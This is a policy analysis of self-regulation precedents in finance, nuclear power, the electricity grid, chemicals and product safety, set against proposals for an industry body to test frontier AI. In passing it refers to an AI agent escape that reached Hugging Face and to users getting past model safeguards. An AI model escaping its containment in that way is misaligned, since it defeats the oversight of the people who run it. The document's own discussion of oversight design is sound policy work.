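
FINRA also examines firms routinely, and riskier firms more often. If an examiner or a tip turns up something suspicious, FINRA can compel a firm under Rule 8210 to hand over documents and its staff to testify. According to the National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms*, the enforcement staff then review whether the evidence is sufficient and set out the proposed charges in a call to the firm, known as a Wells call. The firm has 30 days to reply in writing. It can settle, as most do, or go before a hearing panel, then an appeals council inside FINRA, then the SEC, and finally a federal court.

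Firms are best protected against expulsion. Alpine Securities challenged FINRA on constitutional grounds, and a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

FINRA's disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland cited in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Cases have fallen steadily for a decade. There are signs that enforcement is weak, though the latest drop could also mean that brokers behaved better. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Kahn also reports that whistleblowers accuse FINRA of doing little about problem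 brokers at the biggest firms.

Brokers complain of the opposite. In June 2026 two outside experts hired by FINRA, the law professor Paul Eckert and the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes, made 24 recommendations for its enforcement programme. According to Mondaq's *FINRA's Review Of Its Enforcement Program*, the main ones would protect firms under investigation. A neutral decision-maker would hear objections to burdensome demands for documents, and FINRA would have to bring most cases within five years. At a congressional hearing in December 2023, Representative Ann Wagner criticised FINRA as both too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). Both criticisms may well be right, since a regulator can be heavy-handed with small firms and cautious with large ones.

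### Who pays FINRA and who runs it

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) forecasts operating revenue of $1,623 million, almost all of it from the firms and markets that FINRA oversees.

| Source of revenue, 2026 | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees | $1,089 million | Mainly each firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff |
| User fees | $420 million | Services such as registering and testing brokers |
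| Contract services | $114 million | Mostly surveillance and investigations for stock exchanges |

FINRA's operating expenses are $1,224 million, about 10% less than in its 2025 budget, partly because it paid staff to leave voluntarily. It holds reserves that came originally from the sale of Nasdaq, and aims to keep enough to cover at least a year's spending.

Members pay fees set by a formula, so a firm cannot lower its fees by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Members also do not set the fees on their own. In 2024 FINRA's board unanimously approved a plan for several years of fee increases, which FINRA then had to file with the SEC (FINRA, 2024).

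FINRA sensibly keeps fines out of its budget so that it has no financial reason to impose more of them. It imposed $74.2 million in 2025, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and can spend the money only on certain purposes, such as new technology and investor education. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren worry instead that FINRA goes easy on the brokerages that fund it. In March 2026 FINRA returned $100 million of the previous year's fees to its members, more than it imposed in fines in 2025.

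The board includes governors from member firms, some of whom the firms elect, and public governors from outside the industry. Public governors must outnumber industry governors. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from the public.

FINRA may now be about to drop its public-majority requirement, which dates from a scandal in the 1990s. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. The site is little known, so the report needs some caution, but it fits what FINRA's leaders have argued in public. InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'* reports that Robert Cook, FINRA's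 chief executive, has called for a regulatory structure with "more industry voice".

### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Suppose every dealer in a stock is buying at $20 and selling at $20¼. A dealer who wanted more business could offer to buy at $20⅛, which would halve the spread from 25 cents to 12.5 cents. Dozens of dealers competed in popular stocks, so offers like this should have been common.

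In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, so the spread almost never fell below 25 cents. Similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges traded at every eighth. Neither trading volume nor the other usual explanations accounted for the difference, and Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

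Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths almost at once, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The sudden change is difficult to explain except as the end of an understanding among the dealers.

The SEC published its own investigation in August 1996. It found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and harassed colleagues who broke it, and that NASD had seen signs of this for years without acting. It also found that dealers had too much influence over NASD's committees and disciplinary process. NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement and to give outsiders more power on its board.

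NASD had the expertise to spot the pattern, and the quotes were on its own computers, but it was two academics who exposed it, using data available to outsiders. The SEC eventually intervened, but only after other people had identified the problem. Outsiders would find it much harder to check an AI standards body if it kept its tests secret, as Hassabis proposes, and its results confidential.

### Madoff and Stanford

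Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor examined regularly. He committed his fraud through a separate investment-advice business in the same firm, and FINRA had no authority over investment advisers. Allen Stanford's brokerage sold about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua, and he paid earlier investors with later investors' money.

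After both schemes collapsed, FINRA's board appointed a special committee to review what its examiners had missed. The committee reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about the Stanford certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue these warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within their remit. In the Madoff case, examiners had come across several facts they should have followed up.

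Part of the problem was that FINRA had jurisdiction over brokers, while the frauds ran through an advisory business and a foreign bank. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a similar gap in reviews tied to a model's release. But limited jurisdiction does not fully excuse FINRA, because its examiners could have passed their suspicions to an agency with wider powers.

That agency, the SEC, did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years and had never properly investigated whether he was running a Ponzi scheme. These cases therefore count against regulators in general as much as against self-regulation. They also weaken the assumption that a federal overseer will catch whatever a private body misses.

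### When accountants reviewed one another

Accountants relied on a simpler form of self-regulation until 2002. The large firms that audited America's listed companies reviewed one another's work every three years, under a programme their professional association ran. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review around the end of 2001, just as the bankruptcy of Andersen's client Enron was exposing one of the worst audit failures in American history.

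Accounting firms had little reason to review one another harshly, because the firm under review might be the reviewer next time. Musk's suggestion that AI labs test one another's models has the same weakness. It might work better for AI because a jailbreak is easier to demonstrate than a bad audit. The fierce rivalry between labs might also help, although the large accounting firms were rivals too.

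Congress replaced the system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine firms or revoke their registration. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget. Most of the board's funding comes from listed companies, in proportion to their market value, rather than from the auditors it inspects. The board is more clearly separated from the firms it regulates than any other body in this section.

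That separation did not protect the board from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and hand its work to the SEC, and it survived only because the provision broke the Senate's budget rules. That July its chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC can also weaken the board without a new law, by replacing its members.

### When the issuer pays for the rating

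Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for the ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds. An issuer could then show a planned bond to several agencies and hire whichever promised the best rating.

The results were worst in mortgage securities. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities each working day, and 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities later lost the rating, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash. The agencies also relied on faulty models and lacked good data on house prices, so payment by issuers was not the only cause. But an agency that acted on its doubts risked losing the fee to a competitor. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign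 agencies to issuers. Congress instead ordered a study, and the SEC never introduced the system.

The Council on Foreign Relations considers this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The comparison fits best where a developer chooses its own auditor, as signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to do. It fits FINRA less well, because a broker cannot choose a more lenient regulator. The Cato Institute's proposal would give up some of that advantage by having several specialised private evaluators, each under a different federal agency, compete to develop better tests. Cato recognises that companies may look for the easiest evaluator, and would set a common federal minimum to prevent this. The minimum would have to be high, because competition would push the evaluators' standards down towards it.

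### The case for self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation first point to the industry's expertise. Michael Selig, who chairs the federal agency that oversees derivatives markets, told FINRA's annual conference in May that modern markets are too complex, fast-moving and interconnected for government agencies to oversee alone (Selig (2026), in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*). This argument probably applies even more strongly to frontier AI, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge about how models behave. But the Nasdaq dealers were also experts, and they used their knowledge and committee seats to protect a profitable practice.

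The argument about money is stronger. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that industry funding would let a self-regulatory body pay market wages, free of government salary limits. FINRA's budget shows that an industry can support a large regulator without taxpayer money. The essay answers the objection that companies would capture the body by arguing that they already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would at least give the government and outsiders a defined role. This is a fair answer if the process is open and the outsiders have real votes. It would not have reassured investors in 1993, because NASD's formal process was part of the problem.

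Supporters of an AI body most often argue that it would be fast. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes faster than ordinary federal rulemaking, and backs a FINRA-style body less than a year after the same outlet called for FINRA's abolition. Yet FINRA's rule on restricted firms took 32 months. Hassabis suggests revising an AI body's tests about quarterly, and if the body had to file every revision with the SEC, even the basic 45-day review would take up half of each quarter. FINRA is fast mainly when it doesn't need a new rule, such as when it sends examiners to a firm. An AI body could keep that advantage if the government approved the general requirements and left the individual tests to the technical staff. The government would then have to trust those staff with decisions that could keep a model off the market.

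Compulsory self-regulation also solves a collective action problem that voluntary promises cannot. A lab that spends longer on safety risks falling behind one that does not, so each lab has a reason to do less than it would like. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this problem as central to AI risk. FINRA deals with the equivalent problem among brokers by binding all of them to the same rules.

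Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Financial history supports his first point, since the SEC had to reform NASD and Congress had to replace peer review among accountants. Ramzanali and Lenhart go further in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). They want Congress to create a new expert agency, and they object to governing AI through laws written for other industries.

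### What the AI proposals copy and what they leave out

Google was the first large lab to adopt the model. Thomas, who had proposed such a body himself in April, reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that Google's policy framework of June 2026 used FINRA's structure under the name "FARO". Hassabis's plan the following month copied FINRA's industry funding, specialist staff and independent board majority, and included a broadly similar federal overseer. The White House draft chose the same overseer as FINRA's, the SEC, while SAFA would have no federal overseer.

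Neither Hassabis's plan nor SAFA would make membership compulsory at first. FINRA relies on compulsory membership for almost everything it does, because a broker that dislikes an investigation cannot resign and carry on trading. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI company could leave as soon as a test went badly, and the body would know this when deciding how strict to be.

Under Hassabis's proposal, labs would share a finished model, but he does not describe a power like FINRA's Rule 8210 that would let the body demand internal test results, safety records or testimony from employees. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that outside testers now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. FINRA's examiners missed Stanford's fraud even though they could compel answers from his brokerage.

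FINRA also has a range of penalties, from a small fine to expulsion, each of which can be appealed. Hassabis proposes a test that a model either passes or fails. If the body's only penalty is to keep a model off the market, it will hesitate to impose it for anything short of a catastrophe. A company that loses billions of dollars over a disputed test will also want to challenge the result in court.

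Even a faithful copy of FINRA would work differently in AI because the industry has so few leading companies. FINRA can expel one of its 3,200 firms without disturbing the market, and it doesn't depend on any single firm's fees to pay its staff. SAFA would begin with three founders. If one of them left over a bad result, SAFA could lose a large share of its income and of the models it was set up to test.

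## Industrial precedents in power, chemicals and product safety

A self-regulatory body with few members can criticise those members without driving them away. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates American nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, INPO had 27 members in 2007 and the operators had belonged to it continuously. No law required them to join. Electricity companies, chemical makers and fire insurers have also set up bodies to make their industries safer, with more mixed results.

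### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear plant operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how INPO worked with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991).

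At the time, INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. Its criteria are broader than the NRC's and go beyond the legal minimum, but each plant decides how to meet them. The evaluators include experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings and reports from the public but shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly rated company has to face peers who know its rating.

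INPO has no legal power over the plants and depends on others to give its ratings force. One source of pressure is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the operators. It provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, as Captive International's *Nuclear power captive gets 'Excellent' rating* (2018) reports. The insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs money even if the public never hears of it. INPO can also go to the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by the business scholars King and Lenox, reports that INPO had done so twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

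In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a detailed study of INPO, Joseph Rees attributed its success to the operators' shared fate. After Three Mile Island, the public blamed nuclear power rather than one company, and another meltdown could have closed well-run plants along with bad ones. According to the NRC, the operators saw their position in much the same way when they founded INPO.

Shared fate also helps explain why peer review worked better for nuclear plants than for accountants. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, the other large accounting firms took over many of its clients. A nuclear operator, by contrast, had nothing to gain from a meltdown at another company's plant. AI companies are in between, because a disaster caused by one lab's model could bring the others both new customers and new restrictions.

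It is hard to tell how much safer INPO made the plants. Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's lobby group, NEI, argues that safety and performance have improved together over several decades. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reports that only five of the country's 95 reactors needed additional inspection because of their performance in 2025. But NEI credits the NRC as well as INPO, and there are no non-members to compare with INPO's members. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes this as a typical problem in concentrated industries, where almost every firm joins a programme at once. If all the leading labs joined an AI body together, its effect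 would be just as hard to measure.

INPO's secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it has also kept safety information from the public. INPO and the NRC both warn operators when a fault at one plant might affect others, but only the NRC publishes its warnings. In February 1990, NRC staff were drafting a warning about badly set relief valves, which had caused concern at three plants, when INPO sent the industry its own. The staff dropped theirs as a duplicate. GAO found about 12 such cases in two years and recommended that the NRC publish its warnings even when INPO had already sent its own. Any system for reporting AI incidents would also have to decide who may read the reports.

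The NRC had also cut back one kind of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But the episode shows how a private body can gradually replace a public one without anyone deciding it should. The same could happen to CAISI if SAFA had more money and better testers.

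### Voluntary standards and the 2003 blackout

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began in 1968 as a voluntary organisation, according to UTC (2021), a trade association for utilities' communications networks. NERC sets standards for planning and running the grid so that a fault in one place does not spread, but for more than three decades it could not require electricity companies to follow them.

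On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off more than 50 million customers in Ontario and the US Northeast and Midwest, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. One of the major causes was a failure to follow the voluntary standards, according to *The Lighthouse* from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. Companies on a power grid share a fate at least as much as nuclear operators do, because one company's mistake can physically cut off its neighbours' customers, but that was not enough to make every company follow the standards.

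According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), legislators had drafted bills for compulsory standards as early as 1998. Congress did not pass a law until August 2005, two years after the blackout. The law required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, to put a self-regulatory organisation in charge of reliability. On 20 July 2006, FERC chose NERC, "the only obvious candidate" according to the law firm Troutman's *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards*. The first compulsory standards took effect in June 2007.

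NERC had prepared for the change by turning its operating policies into 90 measurable standards in November 2004. According to NERC's chronology, these took effect on a voluntary basis four months before Congress acted. NERC would have had to do this work anyway, because a regulator can hardly fine a company for breaking a vague policy.

NERC is therefore the best precedent for Hassabis's plan to start with voluntary tests and make them compulsory later. His body could use the voluntary years to turn vague promises into requirements that a court could enforce. However, NERC's own standards became binding after companies had ignored them and a large part of the continent had lost power, not because they had proved effective.

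### A security standard from draft to fine

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards require electricity companies to protect the computer systems the grid depends on. They are the closest precedent for security rules that an industry writes for itself under a federal regulator. The attacks of 11 September 2001 shortened their expected timetable by several years, and NERC issued an "urgent action" standard in 2003, according to Control Engineering's *What you need to know about the NERC CIP standards*.

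The permanent version came about five years after the urgent standard. A drafting team of utility staff and other industry specialists writes a CIP standard, and NERC's members vote on it. If they approve it, NERC sends it to FERC, which can adopt it or return it for further work. Dale Peterson, a security specialist, says the drafters had largely finished version 1 by late 2005. It became a federal rule more than two years later, when FERC approved it on 18 January 2008, according to FERC's page on *Cyber and Grid Security*.

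Companies then had time to adapt before they had to comply in full, which delayed fines further. In one of the largest cases, in January 2019, NERC proposed a $10 million penalty against a utility for 127 violations. This was 11 years after FERC approved version 1 of the standards, which NERC had since revised several times. NERC withheld the utility's name because details of its weaknesses could have helped attackers.

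The delay mattered because the threat changed. In August 2003, three days before the blackout, the MSBlaster worm spread across the internet. Some people blamed it for the blackout, although later reports ruled it out as a cause. Peterson writes that by the time the drafters had largely finished version 1, the era of destructive worms had peaked and was nearing its end. AI cyber capability has changed much faster. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in seven months, less than a third of the time between the CIP draft and its approval.

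Basic precautions go out of date more slowly than tests do. Version 1 concentrated on basic security and prescribed few details. A rule about who may log in to a control system is still useful after a particular worm has disappeared. Rules on who may access a lab's model weights, or how a lab must isolate an agent during a test, could likewise remain useful after a two-year wait for approval.

When FERC approved version 1, it also ordered NERC to make significant changes, so companies had binding rules while the drafters worked on better ones. Version 5 later sorted computer systems into low, medium and high impact, according to how badly their failure could disrupt the grid, and set requirements for each group, as Breaking Energy explains. Companies could then spend more on protecting a major control centre than a minor substation.

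A CIP standard governs how a company protects its own systems, and an auditor can check much of this from access lists and records. NERC does not have to work out what a new kind of machine can do, so its experience is more relevant to preventing another escape like the one that reached Hugging Face than to deciding whether an AI model has reached Critical.

There is little direct evidence of how much the compulsory standards improved safety. The United States has not had a blackout as large as the one in 2003 since the standards took effect, but such blackouts were already rare. No cyberattack had caused a major American blackout before the CIP standards, so it is hard to say what they prevented.

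### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

The evidence is much better for the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to figures cited by King and Lenox. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

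In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes did not set targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much. King and Lenox note that a firm could have complied by using less office paper.

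Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

King and Lenox studied whether embarrassment, new habits and shared expertise could change companies' behaviour without penalties. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, in which federal law requires plants to report their emissions of listed chemicals every year. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

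A simple total would have been misleading, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the amount that a company can spill before it has to report an emergency. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for the alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the real figure was above or below the prediction. A firm improved, in relative terms, if this gap moved in the right direction from one year to the next. Their basic model was:

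$$\text{Improvement} = \beta' x + \delta \cdot RC + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* stands for company characteristics such as size, existing emissions and public visibility. *RC* is 1 for members of Responsible Care and 0 for other firms, *δ* is the difference between members and similar non-members, and *ε* is the part the model cannot explain.

The estimate was negative, meaning that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox then gave each firm or plant its own baseline to account for lasting differences that their data did not capture. The estimate was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

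They also found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong. A company with a bad record could use membership as protection by pointing to the codes after an accident. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements that the programme had not caused.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identified two weaknesses in this study. It estimated plants' output in some years from a figure that companies reported inconsistently. A company might report a 20% fall in a plant's output as 0.8, 8 or 80. The study also did not fully account for the possibility that firms joined for reasons connected to their future pollution. If companies with stubborn problems joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was.

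To solve this, they looked for reasons a company might join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, if local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow may find Responsible Care more attractive. Joining would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change pollution in Louisiana. Plants that belong for this kind of reason allow a fairer comparison.

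*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar non-member plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of normal reductions. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per worker in most of its calculations and increases of 7% to 9% in a few. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but none of these results shows that Responsible Care made plants cleaner.

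The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so this estimate is also uncertain, but both methods showed fewer accidents.

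A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms other people and attracts less attention. The same could be true of AI. Companies have strong reasons to prevent an agent from breaking into a well-known firm, but weaker reasons to prevent thousands of small frauds that nobody can trace to a particular model.

### When outside auditors arrived

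The chemical industry eventually accepted that self-assessment lacked credibility. From 2005, every member of Responsible Care needed certification from an independent auditor and had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and that the company has to renew its certificate every three years.

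Andrew King, co-author of the 2000 study, has cited a federal report that credits this research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise" (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

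The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but no one required its emissions to fall below a given level, so a company that kept careful records could pass even if its plants polluted heavily. Management audits can still be useful. Two studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental standard on which the chemical industry modelled its audits, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others did.

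SAFA's plan to turn the labs' promises into standards of practice carries the same risk. An auditor could confirm that a lab has a safety committee and a written process for approving releases without learning whether users can get past the model's safeguards. Independent auditors would help only if the standard also required them to test the model.

### The insurers' laboratory

By the end of the nineteenth century, electric wiring was spreading quickly and fire losses were rising. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who inspected buildings for fire insurers in Boston, wanted to test electrical products scientifically. The Boston insurers turned him down, so he opened a small laboratory in Chicago with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, as UL's *129 Years* recounts. With backing from insurers, the laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

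A passing test gave little assurance about later products from the same factory. UL issued its first label, for a fire extinguisher, in 1905, and began regular inspections at the manufacturer's plant to check that the extinguishers still met its requirements, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. An early account in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 91.00* (2012) describes inspectors at about 1,000 factories, who examined the output as often as necessary. Only goods that matched the sample tested in Chicago or New York could carry the label. For some industries, UL also followed up on labelled goods in the field.

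Merrill was partly reacting to the 1903 fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, which killed about 600 people. According to UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, he saw how easily companies could sell fire equipment that did not work. A buyer cannot test an extinguisher without using it up, and the label gave buyers a simple way to recognise one that an expert had examined.

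Manufacturers pay UL for its tests, much as bond issuers pay rating agencies, and might shop around for a lenient laboratory. Fire insurers made this less attractive because they had to pay when a building burned down, so they had no use for a label that was easy to get. Credit-rating agencies had no group of customers who were both expert and certain to lose money from a bad rating.

By 1923 more than six million fire extinguishers carried UL's mark, which now appears on over 22 billion products a year. These figures show that manufacturers and buyers value the label, but not how many fires it prevented. Better building codes, sprinklers and fire brigades also made cities safer over the same period.

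Copies of an AI model's weights are identical, but a developer can loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools after the test. An AI inspector would therefore have to compare the service customers are using with the version that passed. UL's factory inspectors came as often as necessary, and an AI inspector would need the same freedom.

### Which conditions AI companies meet

AI companies clearly meet one condition for successful self-regulation because there are few of them. A small group can notice when one member is shirking. A company that makes up a large part of its industry also gains enough from the industry's good reputation to contribute more than its share. King and Lenox give the example of Du Pont in chemicals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position, which probably explains why they are willing to build SAFA before their competitors have agreed to join.

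AI labs meet the condition of shared fate only in part. After the government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI accepted restrictions on its own next release, so one company's trouble spread to another. But a business can switch to another AI model fairly easily after a scandal, whereas a household cannot switch to a different nuclear plant. AI labs also lack the protection from competition that regulation gave nuclear operators. Rees noted that because the operators competed less, they had less to lose by sharing what they knew.

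SAFA would also find it harder to bring in every dangerous actor. *Policing pollution*, a study by the Australian Institute of Criminology, argues that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free riders to comply too. Congress did this by law for electricity. In nuclear power, the operators' joint insurer helped enforce compliance, and every plant already needed a federal licence. SAFA would have no law or licensing requirement behind it, and a lab outside it could release a model that damaged every member's reputation.

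AI companies largely lack a regulator in reserve. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because INPO's members knew the NRC could step in if they ignored their peers. AI companies have some reason to fear the Commerce Department after its June order against Anthropic, but the NRC had inspectors at every plant and a procedure for judging INPO's complaints. It is unclear which agency would investigate if SAFA reported a member to the government, or what that agency could order.

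AI companies also lack insurers with enough at stake to demand strict tests. Much of the damage from a cyberattack falls on the victims, who had no say in how the developer built the model. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put the labs' own money at risk, but it does not yet exist.

King and Lenox concluded that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it. Federal law required thousands of chemical plants to report their emissions in the same form every year. This allowed researchers with no special access to discover that Responsible Care was not making its members cleaner, while the association was still praising the programme. No comparable public record exists for AI models. An AI body could provide one by publishing how each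 model performed against the same attacks, leaving out details that would help attackers. If it kept its results confidential, as INPO does, it would need a regulator with full access to them, like the NRC, which regulates INPO's plants.

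## Organisations that already set AI and computer-security standards

Several organisations already write standards for AI or test AI models, so a new body would overlap with them. Most published standards cover how a company manages its AI work or protects its AI systems from attackers. Far fewer people work on testing whether a model can itself attack other systems, and they have no agreed standard for doing so.

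### A management standard for AI companies

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company that adopts it has to write an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks of its systems, and fix the problems its internal audits find. Independent certifiers can check all this and issue a certificate. ISO and IEC do not test models or certify companies themselves.

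ISO/IEC 42001 has much the same limits as the management audits in the chemical industry. It requires a company to have a process for dealing with risk but does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate is some evidence that the company runs its AI work in an orderly way, but it can't be used to predict how many Firefox exploits the company's next model can write.

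### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to standards. JTC 21, a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards. Companies can show that they comply without following the standards, but if a company follows one that the European Commission has approved, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it first checks each standard against the Act and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

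CEN and CENELEC missed their autumn 2025 deadline and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026). Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames limited resources, a tight timetable, and the need for consensus in JTC 21, one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The committee also could not simply copy international standards, because existing work did not cover everything in the AI Act.

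A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members vote and anyone can comment, and then a formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional rules that let JTC 21 skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version, so the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned these measures could undermine consensus.

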